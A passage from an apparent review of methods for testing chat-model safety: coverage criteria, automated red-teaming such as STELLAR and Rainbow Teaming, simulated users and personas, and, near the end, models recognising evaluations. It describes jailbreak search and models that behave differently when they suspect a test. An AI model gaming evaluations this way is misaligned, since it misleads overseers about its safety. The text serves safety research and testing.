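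Measuring neuron coverage in large language models takes a lot of storage. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal activity for 8,000 queries. They ruled out several refinements of neuron coverage because these also require each neuron's normal range over the whole training set, and the 8,000 queries equal only 0.0002% of that set.

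A bigger problem is that any change of wording activates different neurons, whether or not the change matters for safety. If a test set contains only requests about weapons, adding a request for a soup recipe will probably raise the set's coverage, though the new request tests nothing about weapons.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the neurons in Llama 2, an open model from Meta, ordinary test texts covered. The same texts covered 97% at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. On BERT, an older and smaller model, they covered 100% at the lowest threshold, so no further test could have raised the figure.

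### Whether higher coverage means more failures

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage tracks failures. They used seven coverage criteria and six language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were classifying news, judging sentiment, comparing pairs of questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, translating and summarising.

For the classification tasks, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't change the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it misjudge whether two questions meant the same thing.

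The error-causing copies and the harmless ones raised coverage by nearly the same amount, whereas the error-causing copies should have raised it much more if coverage tracked failures. One criterion counts neurons pushed outside their usual range. On models with the same basic design as today's chatbots, the harmless copies raised it by 21.6 percentage points and the error-causing copies by 22.1. Across all models and criteria, the average difference was about 0.3 points. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage still had room to change, so some of it is real, but it is too small to help a tester much.

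Coverage was better at tracking variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on the classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order, with a varied set of texts above sets of near-copies. In nearly every case, adding a new category of text raised coverage more than adding the same amount of text from an existing category. Neuron coverage can therefore help to spot a repetitive test set, though it provides little information about where the failures are.

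Ren and colleagues then used coverage to generate tests. Starting from 1,000 texts, they made 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the coverage-guided runs, they kept and further altered any variant that raised coverage.

| Method | Variants that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
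| Guided by neurons above or below their usual range | 1,815 |
| Guided by neurons above their usual range | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Plain neuron coverage found only 15 more errors than random changes, a difference well within chance. Combining the three criteria found 456 more, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from repeated editing, since several changes to a text are more likely to cause an error than one. A run that kept variants at random for further editing would show how much coverage itself contributes. The errors are also wrong labels on short texts, so the link between coverage and unsafe answers in chat could be stronger or weaker.

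### RACC and directions linked to known harms

A model's internal activity contains information about safety. Zhou and colleagues gave a Llama 2 chat model 200 queries of each of four kinds and compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for a text at each layer. In the last layer, ordinary questions and their paraphrases formed one group, harmful requests that the model refuses formed another, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, formed a third. All the jailbreaks had machine-written text added at the end, which may account for some of the separation.

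Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure coverage using only the part of this activity that concerns safety. The method has four steps:

1. The tester collects a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across the kinds of harm that the test should cover.
2. The model reads each prompt, and the tester records its hidden states in four middle layers.
3. In each layer, principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which these hidden states vary most.
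4. The tester runs the test prompts through the model and projects their hidden states onto these directions.

The score of a test prompt x on direction j is

```
score_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − m)
```

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, m is the average hidden state of the calibration set and v_j is the direction. Some directions are easy to interpret. On one model, the prompts with the highest scores on one direction were about weapons, and on another they were about self-harm.

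Six criteria define coverage in terms of these scores. The first three in the table apply to each direction separately, and the other three apply to combinations of directions.

| Criterion | What it measures, with the default settings |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of directions on which at least one prompt scores above 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Share of directions that rank among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
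| Feature intensity coverage | Share of score levels reached, with ten levels for each direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of 32 groups of similar calibration prompts that at least one test prompt falls into |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of the 2,016 pairs of directions on which a single prompt scores above 2.5 on both |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of the 32 groups with at least one test prompt far from the group's centre |

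Wei and colleagues wanted criteria by which reworded and benign prompts would not raise coverage and successful jailbreaks would raise it most. To test the criteria, they started with a set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of one kind at a time. They used three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each and two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. The table gives the average change in coverage for RACC's six criteria and for five older neuron criteria.

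| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Benign prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC's clearest advantage is on benign prompts, which raised coverage under the neuron criteria more than any other kind of prompt did. Plain neuron coverage hardly contributed to that rise, because it was already at 99% or more before any prompts were added. The results on rewordings are mixed. On ORBench, rewordings raised RACC's coverage more than half as much as new harmful prompts did.

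The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised the neuron criteria more than they raised RACC, and they raised RACC only slightly more than other harmful prompts did. Wei and colleagues also varied RACC's settings on one model, Vicuna. In their SorryBench figures, jailbreaks never raised the single-direction criteria more than additional harmful prompts did at any setting, and usually raised them less, although they write that jailbreaks consistently raised these criteria more.

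RACC seems useful for sorting prompts. In one experiment, half of the candidates in the SorryBench pool were rewordings or benign prompts. Once half of the pool had been selected, 70% of the prompts chosen using RACC's combined score were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria. Random selection would give about 50%, so the neuron criteria did worse than chance. In another pool, 70% of the jailbreak attempts had failed. By the halfway point, RACC had selected about 110 successful attempts and the neuron criteria about 89. This is the most direct evidence that RACC's coverage tracks failures, but it concerns only jailbreaks.

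### Harmless-looking messages from people in distress

RACC may overlook the rare messages that matter most for users in distress. It takes its directions from harmful requests and aims to give benign prompts no credit. The message about aircraft stealing thoughts asks for nothing harmful, so it might add no coverage, even though the model could harm the user by confirming the delusion. A tester who used RACC to filter candidates could then discard the message as irrelevant. This is an inference from RACC's design, as Wei and colleagues did not test messages of this kind.

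One of their experiments supports the inference. They took the directions from only two categories of harm and measured the coverage of three equally large test sets. Coverage was highest for the test set from the same two categories, 10% lower for the one that shared only one category, and 25% lower for the one that shared neither. Delusions may be further from the calibration prompts than these categories were from each other, since the categories all consisted of harmful requests. The projection also discards everything outside the 64 directions, so a message could be very unlike the calibration prompts and still have low scores.

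There is also evidence against it. The directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, and the calculation does not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A harmless message can therefore score highly if it shares a subject with some harmful prompts. A question about how the model protects user data from hackers scored above the threshold on 24 directions, so it alone covered 276 pairs, or 14% of the total. A distressed message that mentions self-harm might score highly for the same reason, while a distressed message about aircraft might not.

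A tester could settle the question with two calibration sets. One would contain only harmful requests, as in RACC. The other would also include messages from users with delusions, mania or strong emotional reliance on the model, and calm messages on the same subjects. The tester would then add new messages from distressed users to an ordinary safety test set and measure the change in coverage under each calibration. If coverage rose only with the second calibration, the inference would be right. The tester would also try new calm messages as a control. If they raised coverage just as much, the directions would reflect the subject and not the user's state. The experiment could be small, since RACC behaved mostly as intended with 20 calibration prompts. But it can only help with types of message that someone has already thought of.

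### Concepts from ordinary text, and closed models

Directions in a model's hidden states can be found without starting from harmful prompts. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break hidden states down into thousands of concepts, which another model then labels. Because no one picks the concepts in advance, they may include some that a safety team would not list. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses the same kind of concepts to measure the coverage of generated data.

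Bohacek and colleagues examined ten benchmarks using the concepts of Llama 3.1, another Meta model. They found 314 concepts missing altogether, including one for explaining why the assistant needs more information. Keeping professional boundaries during role-play, which is relevant to users who become attached to a chatbot, was among the least covered. These gaps are unsurprising, since the benchmarks covered facts, maths, reasoning and bias. The model also scored badly on concepts about setting boundaries, meaning that it gave wrong answers to the benchmark questions that activated them. Those scores don't show how it would treat an attached user. The method also can't detect that the benchmarks miss a concept if the model doesn't represent that concept.

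Outsiders usually can't apply any of these methods directly to models such as ChatGPT or Claude, because companies seldom give access to hidden states. Wei and colleagues leave the question of closed models unanswered, and the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can instead run the test messages through an open model and measure coverage there. When Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama's results with the concepts of a smaller Google model, they found similar broad themes, though the individual concepts didn't match one to one. An outsider could use an open model to find subjects that a test set neglects, but would still have to send messages about them to the closed model and grade its answers.

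## Choosing messages that fill the gaps

Once a tester has a list of purposes or a grid of features, the empty cells show where tests are missing. Most methods of filling them follow the same loop:

1. Describe the possible messages as a list, a grid or a set of ranges.
2. Sort the existing tests into it and find the empty cells.
3. Write, generate or look up messages for some of those cells, and check that each message fits its cell.
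4. Send the messages to the model and grade its answers.
5. Record which cells now contain a test and which contain a failure, then go back to step 2.

The check in step 3 matters because language models write most of these messages and don't always follow the description. When two experts reviewed 50 messages generated for Sorokin and colleagues' navigation tests, they judged 93.5% valid on average. At that rate, about 27 cells in a 420-cell grid with one message each would only appear to be covered.

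### Steering generation toward uncovered purposes

Scenario Studio, the tool presented in *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents*, generates tests in rounds to keep them from clustering around one topic. It keeps a policy graph, which maps everything the agent under test is supposed to handle, and a coverage tracker, which records the purposes that existing scenarios cover. Each new round targets the purposes still uncovered. Testers can use other generators to write the scenarios.

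In a trial on a general support assistant, scenarios generated by Scenario Studio covered 110 of 127 reference queries (86.6%), while those from an existing tool, DeepEval Synthesizer, covered 20 (15.7%). This metric doesn't count failures, and purposes missing from the 127 queries don't affect it. It also depends on judging whether a scenario covers a query. Two judges agreed on 89.0% to 95.3% of items, which on 127 queries would leave about 6 to 14 in dispute, far fewer than the 90 that separate the two tools.

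Much of Scenario Studio's lead over DeepEval Synthesizer is due to DeepEval generating everything in a single pass from background documents. When compared with plain prompts to GPT-5.2, Scenario Studio with a comparable model led by 14.9 percentage points, or about 19 queries. This comparison is probably a better measure of what the policy graph and the steering add together. Even guided rounds produced many repetitive scenarios. Consolidating the scenarios afterwards removed 31% to 37% of them and slightly improved coverage.

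Gap-directed generation suits known purposes that nobody has tested yet. It needs a list of purposes. A general chat model has no such list, but a company's published rules can partly replace one. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) describes POLARIS, a tool that turns written safety policies into a graph and follows its links to generate tests. It can test a rule that testers overlooked, but it would probably miss the user who hears aircraft stealing thoughts, because that message breaks no rule. The list should also include things the system must not do. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), who test systems of several cooperating agents, require tests for the tools an agent may not use as well as the tools it may use.

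### Evolving messages toward failures

Search-based testing uses the model's answers to decide what to try next, so that, unlike gap-directed generation, it gives priority to cells where the model is likely to fail. Sorokin and colleagues' tool, STELLAR, does this with a procedure modelled on evolution. The tester defines three kinds of features: content (such as the safety category or the type of venue a driver wants), style (such as politeness and slang), and perturbation (such as missing words and typing errors).

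STELLAR turns each combination of features into a row of numbers. Values with a natural order become fractions, so in a list of the ratings 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 0.25. Values without an order get their position in a list, such as 0 for a hospital and 1 for a bar. A run then has five steps:

1. STELLAR draws 20 random combinations, and a language model writes a message for each. A polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4 becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
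2. The system under test answers, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).
3. STELLAR picks parents, favouring the combinations with the lowest scores.
4. It swaps features between parents. "Restaurant, Italian, 4" and "bar, German, 5" can become "restaurant, German, 4" and "bar, Italian, 5". It also changes some features at random, for instance from a restaurant to a bakery.
5. The new combinations become messages, the system answers them, and the worst-scoring ones survive into the next round.

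In runs of two or three hours, STELLAR found an average of 2.5 times as many failures as the existing methods, and up to 4.3 times as many. Plain coverage looked less promising in the same experiments. ASTRAL, which fills its grid evenly, beat random testing on only two of the six models in the safety tests.

Some of STELLAR's lead may come from grading errors. The grader for the safety tests, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.79 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. A search for low scores will also favor good answers that the grader wrongly marks down, while random testing will not. People could review a sample of the failures from each method to estimate how much of the lead comes from these errors.

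STELLAR also tends to find the same fault repeatedly, since a combination that fails has many similar offspring. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) changes the search to counter this. The new version keeps an archive of failures and rewards messages whose embeddings are far from the nearest failure in the archive. It also regularly replaces some of the messages that cause no failure. The variant with the best balance chooses each replacement by drawing a batch of random candidates and taking the one furthest from the archive.

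The study covers five systems and more than a million tests. To count kinds of failure, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods, grouped similar ones into clusters and measured the share of clusters each method reached. The table gives averages across models for four of the systems, and "diversified" refers to the variant just described.

| System | Failures: STELLAR | Failures: diversified | Failures: random | Kinds: STELLAR | Kinds: diversified | Kinds: random |
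|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, safety questions | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

On the fifth system, a BMW prototype for car controls, the share of kinds covered rose only from 95% to 96%. Diversified search found fewer failures than STELLAR but covered more kinds on all five systems.

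To compare kinds, the researchers drew samples of equal size, so if one method found 216 failures and another 73, they drew 73 from each. This measures variety per failure fairly, but it doesn't show which method reached more kinds in total. STELLAR may have reached as many because it collected far more failures. Random testing also did as well as diversified search on average (78% each) and better on safety questions, the only one of the five settings that involves general chat models. "Random" here means drawing from the grid of features, where the tester's list determines how often a rare value such as heavy slang comes up. A random sample of real conversations would contain far fewer rare combinations.

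Search is good at finding combinations of features that nobody would think to write, such as a polite request that has two missing words and falls in a particular safety category. But it can only recombine features that the tester has supplied.

### Changing one reply late in a conversation

STELLAR writes single messages, so it can't find faults that appear only after a particular exchange. Simulating whole conversations from the beginning finds these faults slowly, because simulated users tend to be cooperative and the early turns are much the same every time. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a method that saves the complete state of a conversation before every user turn. A language model then picks the turn where a different user reply would most change what follows. It writes three alternative replies that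 keep the user's goal, and the method continues the conversation from the one least similar to the original reply.

The researchers tested this on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. With 12 conversations per task, ordinary simulation found 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) that the agent wrote, and at least one failure in 78 tasks. Replacing four of the 12 with branches from saved conversations raised these figures to 16.2 failures and 81 tasks, which is a clear gain in efficiency but a small one in coverage. Branching at a chosen turn without asking for different replies found failures in only 75 tasks, so the unusual replies seem to provide most of the value for filling gaps.

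Giving the simulated user a plan has a larger effect. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), 82.7% of conversations failed when the simulated user had a strategy for provoking failures, compared with 19.2% when it had none. Using a strategy also uncovered 2.96 times as many types of failure per conversation. But conversations with a strategy were slower, and the tests completed only 2,895 of them, compared with 5,655 without. The simulated users with a strategy were also adversarial, unlike most drivers.

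### Keeping the strongest example in every cell

Quality-diversity search combines a grid with a search for failures. It keeps the most effective message found in each cell, so a very successful message in one cell can't displace weaker ones in other cells. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, dates from 2015. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to chat models, using a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles.

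Suppose a small grid crosses two purposes with two kinds of spelling, and a grader scores how bad each answer is, from 0 to 1. Two updates might go like this:

| Cell | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting question, standard spelling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Voting question, misspelled | empty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delusion, standard spelling | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Delusion, misspelled | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

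In the first update, the search targets the empty cell. It takes the voting question in standard spelling as a parent, and a language model rewrites it with errors. The answer to the new message scores 0.3, and the search adds the message because the cell is empty. In the second update, the search targets the weakest cell and takes the well-spelled message about a delusion as the parent. The misspelled version scores 0.6, so it replaces the cell's old message, which scored 0.2. If the new version had scored 0.1, the search would have discarded it.

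Rainbow Teaming follows the same pattern, but it chooses the target cell before writing the message and favours cells where it has had little success. It discards a new message that is too similar to its parent. A judge model then compares the two answers directly, because a fixed scale cannot show that a new message is better than one that already has the top score.

After 2,000 updates, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe answers from the Llama models, and 98% did from two other models. Versions of the search that worked on each cell separately or ignored earlier prompts did worse, so borrowing parents from other cells helped. The 92% is the share of cells for which the search eventually found a prompt that worked, not the failure rate on a typical message in those cells.

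Later versions keep more than one message per cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) stores every prompt whose answer a judge model rates as at least about 60% likely to be unsafe. Against one model this produced about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. A grid of 100 cells with one prompt each can't hold more than 100, so the increase comes from the storage rule and doesn't show that the search reached new cells. The extra prompts can still help a developer learn whether a fault depends on one phrasing. To estimate a cell's failure rate, the tester would also have to keep the prompts that didn't get an unsafe answer.

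If a score above 0.5 counts as a failure in the small example, the first update raised coverage from 75% to 100% but found no failures, while the second found one and left coverage unchanged. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shows how far coverage and the number of failures found can diverge on real models. Its grid has 625 cells, with one axis for how indirect a request is and the other for how much authority the user claims.

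| Model | Cells filled | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 |

GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage. It also had no failures, but this is partly because Munshi and colleagues counted only scores above 0.50 as failures. GPT-5-Mini's scores averaged 0.47 and peaked at exactly 0.50, so a slightly lower cut-off would have turned many of the filled cells into failures.

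Covering most of a grid also reveals little about how severe the worst remaining cell is. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) studies models that grade steps of reasoning, but its argument applies to any grid. Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severity and treated every cell the search visited as repaired. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the worst remaining fault did not change. At 96%, it was still 62% as severe as the worst fault at the start. They also prove that no coverage below 100% can guarantee a milder worst case, because a single unvisited cell may be the worst.

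### Simulating the range of users

To reach unusual situations, a tester can start from the person writing the message rather than from features of the message, such as spelling and risk category. Language models asked for a varied group of users usually produce agreeable, stereotypical people. Datasets that match population statistics contain few people of rare kinds, because they include them only in proportion to their numbers.

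Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, aim for the full range of possible people instead. Their method turns a short description, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", into a few axes, such as budget and dietary preferences. A persona generator, a piece of code that calls a language model, first writes short descriptions of people one after another, deciding where each person stands on every axis. It then expands all the descriptions into full personas at the same time. This second step can run quickly without affecting how the group is spread across the axes, because the first step has already set each person's position.

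The researchers did not write the final generator by hand. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. For each version, 25 simulated people answered a questionnaire, and their average answers on each axis placed them as points in a space. Six measures then described how well the points filled it:

| Measure | What it describes |
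|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the space that lies near a persona, estimated from random points |
| Convex hull volume | Size of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas |
| Minimum distance | Gap between the two most similar personas |
| Average distance | Typical gap between two personas |
| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty region, where lower is better |
| KL divergence | Departure from an even spread, where lower is better |

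Using several measures prevents easy cheating. For example, two groups of identical people at opposite extremes would have a high average distance but a minimum distance of zero. Most of the best generators ended up choosing positions with a sampling formula that spreads points evenly. The language model then only had to describe a person who fits each position, so its tendency to describe typical people had less influence.

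On questionnaires not used in the optimisation, the best generator reached 82% coverage, compared with 73% for the next best method. Paglieri and colleagues also compared the answers of 100 personas with those of 1,000 real people on a standard personality test. The personas spanned 62.9% of the real people's range, against 54.1% for a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the same goal and 51.5% for a dataset built on US statistics. A separate group of real people spanned 91.1%, so even the best simulated group missed a good part of the variety among real people.

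The experiment most relevant to testing used two imaginary products, a meal-delivery plan and an assistant for people moving to London. Simulated users reacted to each product, and a judge model listed the problems they raised. The evolved generator found 76.9% of all known problems with the meal plan and 78.9% with the moving assistant, compared with 73.8% and 73.7% for the generator written by Claude. The difference for the meal plan is within the margin of error. A designer could easily forget some of these problems, such as people in shared flats having too little fridge space for a week's meals, or older customers only being able to order by landline.

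Personas reach situations that a grid of message features leaves out, but someone or something still has to choose the axes along which they vary, and each questionnaire typically had only two or three. A person with delusions will appear only if one of those axes covers that kind of trait. Simulating such users also calls for caution, because *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated conversations fell furthest short of the variety of real ones on emotional wellbeing.

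### Clinical scripts and hand-written seeds

People with experience of vulnerable users can describe situations that a language model would make seem milder than they are. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (Frances, 2026), the psychiatrist Allen Frances interviews Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology, and the software engineer Stenqvist about a project that draws on such experience. They propose scripts for simulated patients, based on the clinical literature on psychosis, suicide, eating disorders and social isolation. A script specifies how the patient behaves throughout the conversation, including how they respond when the chatbot urges them to seek help.

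The scripts are meant to catch drift, where a chatbot answers the first mention of suicidal thoughts well but gives way as the user becomes more insistent. Monperrus and Stenqvist suggest checking the answers over 20, 50 and 100 exchanges. They would judge the answers with questions a clinical supervisor might ask about a trainee, such as whether the chatbot encourages the person to seek help elsewhere. A good therapist accepts that a patient feels overwhelmed but questions the belief that nobody cares. A chatbot that affirms both the feeling and the belief might use no forbidden word and pass a test that covers only harmful content.

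This remains a proposal. By February 2026, clinicians had not checked whether the simulated patients seemed realistic or whether the scoring would catch what a clinician would. Monperrus and Stenqvist also go too far in saying that AI companies' safety teams don't run long tests of this kind, since OpenAI had already described its test set of long conversations about self-harm. The proposal's distinctive contribution is clinical knowledge of how a condition develops over many messages, so its scripts will be weakest on situations that clinicians rarely see.

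For subjects without such specialists, Google's guide recommends that testers write a small seed set by hand, with dozens of examples per category, and then expand it with software. The seeds should be as close as possible to what users would send. They should vary in length, vocabulary and phrasing, and cover different topics and regions within each policy. The guide also warns that safety filters are likely to catch very toxic language, so subtler wording tests the model better.

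Hand-written seeds are an easy way to make generated messages less uniform in style. But they cover only what their writers think of, and software that expands a seed set mostly produces variations on what is already there. If no seed is a message from a frightened user at three in the morning, thousands of variants probably won't include such a message either.

### Mining real conversations for small groups

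All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right purpose, feature, axis or condition. Records of real conversations don't, so they are the best source of message types that are missing from every list. They can also improve the other methods. For example, Sorokin and colleagues reviewed real user interactions when choosing the style features for STELLAR's navigation tests.

To find rare types, a tester can embed each conversation prefix, group similar ones and read a few from every group, however small. Suppose a million conversations fall into 1,000 groups of very different sizes, and one group consists of the 100 conversations of a rare type. A tester who reads five from each group will read 5,000 conversations, including five of the rare type. A random sample of 5,000 would contain half an example of it on average. This method deliberately distorts the real proportions of each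 type, whereas a replay meant to estimate failure rates has to preserve them.

As with the regions of an embedding space, rare conversations may end up inside a larger group. For instance, a conversation about aircraft stealing thoughts might be grouped with ordinary complaints about aircraft noise. Testers should also read the conversations furthest from the centre of their group, and try more than one way of grouping. There is little published evidence on how often small groups in chat logs are important types of conversation and how often they are just noise.

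*Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (2024) makes tests for customer-service agents by splitting each generated conversation at every user message and storing what came before. Applying the same method to logs would turn a conversation with ten user messages into ten tests, each including the conversation up to that point. A rare message from late in a conversation would therefore keep the context that makes it rare.

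Testers can also alter a recorded conversation to create a similar case that no user has sent. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that builds a graph of an agent's usual procedures from recorded runs and then changes one step. In one test, the user asks for the details of a reservation before the agent has established which one, and the agent passes only if it asks the user to specify.

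A graph built this way records what happened but not what should have happened. *AdaT²* (2026) makes this criticism of AgentEval, where the model that writes a test must also supply the expected answer, often from general rules of conversation. AdaT² instead looks for conditions that the agent itself states, for instance when it explains a refusal, and writes some requests that meet them and some that don't. For example, if a bank's agent changes an account only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details, one test would supply two and another only one. This works if the agent states its rules correctly. There may be no such rule for answering a distressed user, and the tester needs a clinician to say what a good answer would be.

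Logs contain nothing from people who avoid the product, and privacy rules can remove the smallest groups of conversations, as in the Claude data that Free Systems used. A company can let a few authorised staff read such conversations and write new messages of the same type for the test set, but outside testers rarely have that option.

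## Whether an invented rare message gives a valid result

Testers have to invent rare messages when they can't read real conversations, or when a company is preparing for a situation that hasn't come up yet. A result on an invented message applies to real users only if the message resembles what such users write, the model responds as it would to a real one, the tester has defined a good answer, and the grader can recognise it. For example, a model might give an excellent, correctly graded answer to a message about a delusion that reads like a psychiatrist's case notes, yet respond badly to a frightened person writing in fragments.

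### Resemblance to real users

Ecological validity is the extent to which an experiment reflects real settings and its results carry over to them. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas with language models. In 65% of the studies, the main text didn't discuss whether the personas were representative, and 60% used fully constructed settings that were unlikely to reflect how people use these models. For instance, one study asked a model to suppose that "there is a person who is politically liberal and opposes increased military expansion", although real users rarely introduce themselves like this.

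The review includes studies of personalisation and bias, so its percentages aren't specific to safety tests. Representativeness matters less in targeted probing, which doesn't try to match the population, but each message should still be one that a real user might send. Batzner and colleagues treat representativeness and realism as separate questions, because a persona with accurate demographics can still take part in a conversation that no user would have.

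In longer tests, the simulated user's replies also have to be realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people would push back. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The agent also succeeded more often with customers played by models than with those played by people.

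Simulated users who cooperate too easily could be a serious problem in tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. If a simulated patient thanks the chatbot and agrees to call a helpline, the test ends before the patient has put any pressure on the chatbot to give way.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (May 2026) uses real conversations to develop instructions that make simulated users less agreeable, for example by making them terse, forgetful or suspicious. In a blinded comparison of 87 retail conversations, people judged the default simulated users to be human 46.5% of the time, the improved ones 80.4% of the time, and real people 80.0% of the time.

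Passing as human is a weaker standard than behaving like real users, though. In the same study's general chat experiment, a classifier scored the improved users 0.990 for human-likeness and real people 0.989. But a more direct comparison of how they wrote, shared information, asked for clarification and reacted to errors gave the improved users 49.7 out of 100 and groups of real people 81.4.

Simulated users can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent completed none of the hardest tasks with simulated users but 30.8% of them with real American users. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of both gaps, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. The average gap between simulated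 and real success was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that represents most users fairly well may therefore represent a smaller group badly.

Different personas can produce very different results without being realistic. In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) tested eight personas in about 49,000 simulated conversations. The agent met the user's goal 51.2% of the time with a budget-conscious persona and 67.0% with a knowledgeable and compliant one. Khedar and colleagues write that the personas faithfully reproduce real differences in difficulty, but they had not yet had people judge whether the simulated messages were realistic. The results therefore show that the choice of persona strongly affects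 the score, but not that real budget-conscious customers would fare that much worse. The personas' emotions also stay fixed throughout a conversation, while a real person may become more upset as the agent keeps failing.

### Why realism is hardest to check for the rarest types

The obvious way to check an invented message is to compare it with real ones, but there are few real examples of the rarest types. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* drew on 495 real customer-service conversations. A type that makes up 0.01% of messages, such as those with possible signs of psychosis or mania, would appear only about ten times in a random sample of 100,000.

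Ten examples can reveal a gross error but little else. Suppose half of the real messages of this type consist of short fragments. A sample of ten will contain three to seven such messages about 89% of the time, so the tester usually cannot rule out a generator that writes fragments only 30% of the time, or one that does so 70% of the time. Checking combinations of features, such as fragments sent late at night after a long conversation, would take far more examples.

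The available examples may also be unrepresentative. The classifiers that find them probably detect openly stated delusions more often than hinted ones. A generator that imitates the examples perfectly would then produce too few guarded messages, which may be the ones a chat model is most likely to misread.

Clinicians can help by trying to tell real and invented messages apart in a mixed set. A tester with no real messages can still ask clinicians, or people who have recovered from a delusional episode, what seems wrong with the invented ones. The tester can also try the same generator on a related but more common type of message, such as those from people in a low mood. If those messages are unrealistic, there is little reason to trust the generator on delusions. Realistic ones offer some reassurance, but the generator may still be much worse at imitating the rarer condition.

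If a model confirms a delusion in reply to a stilted message, the developer has a fault to fix, even if no real user would write that message. A good answer to the same message is less informative, because the stilted wording may have made the delusion easier for the model to recognise.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Even a realistic message can give a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that this can bias results in either direction. The model may try to pass the test, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because doing so seems to have no real consequences.

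Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- **Detection when asked.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole trajectory, meaning the record of the conversation and the model's actions, and classified it as real use or a test.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitor checked whether the model's own reasoning explicitly said that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
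- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for what OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the story of the scenario, for example about how a grader will score the answer.

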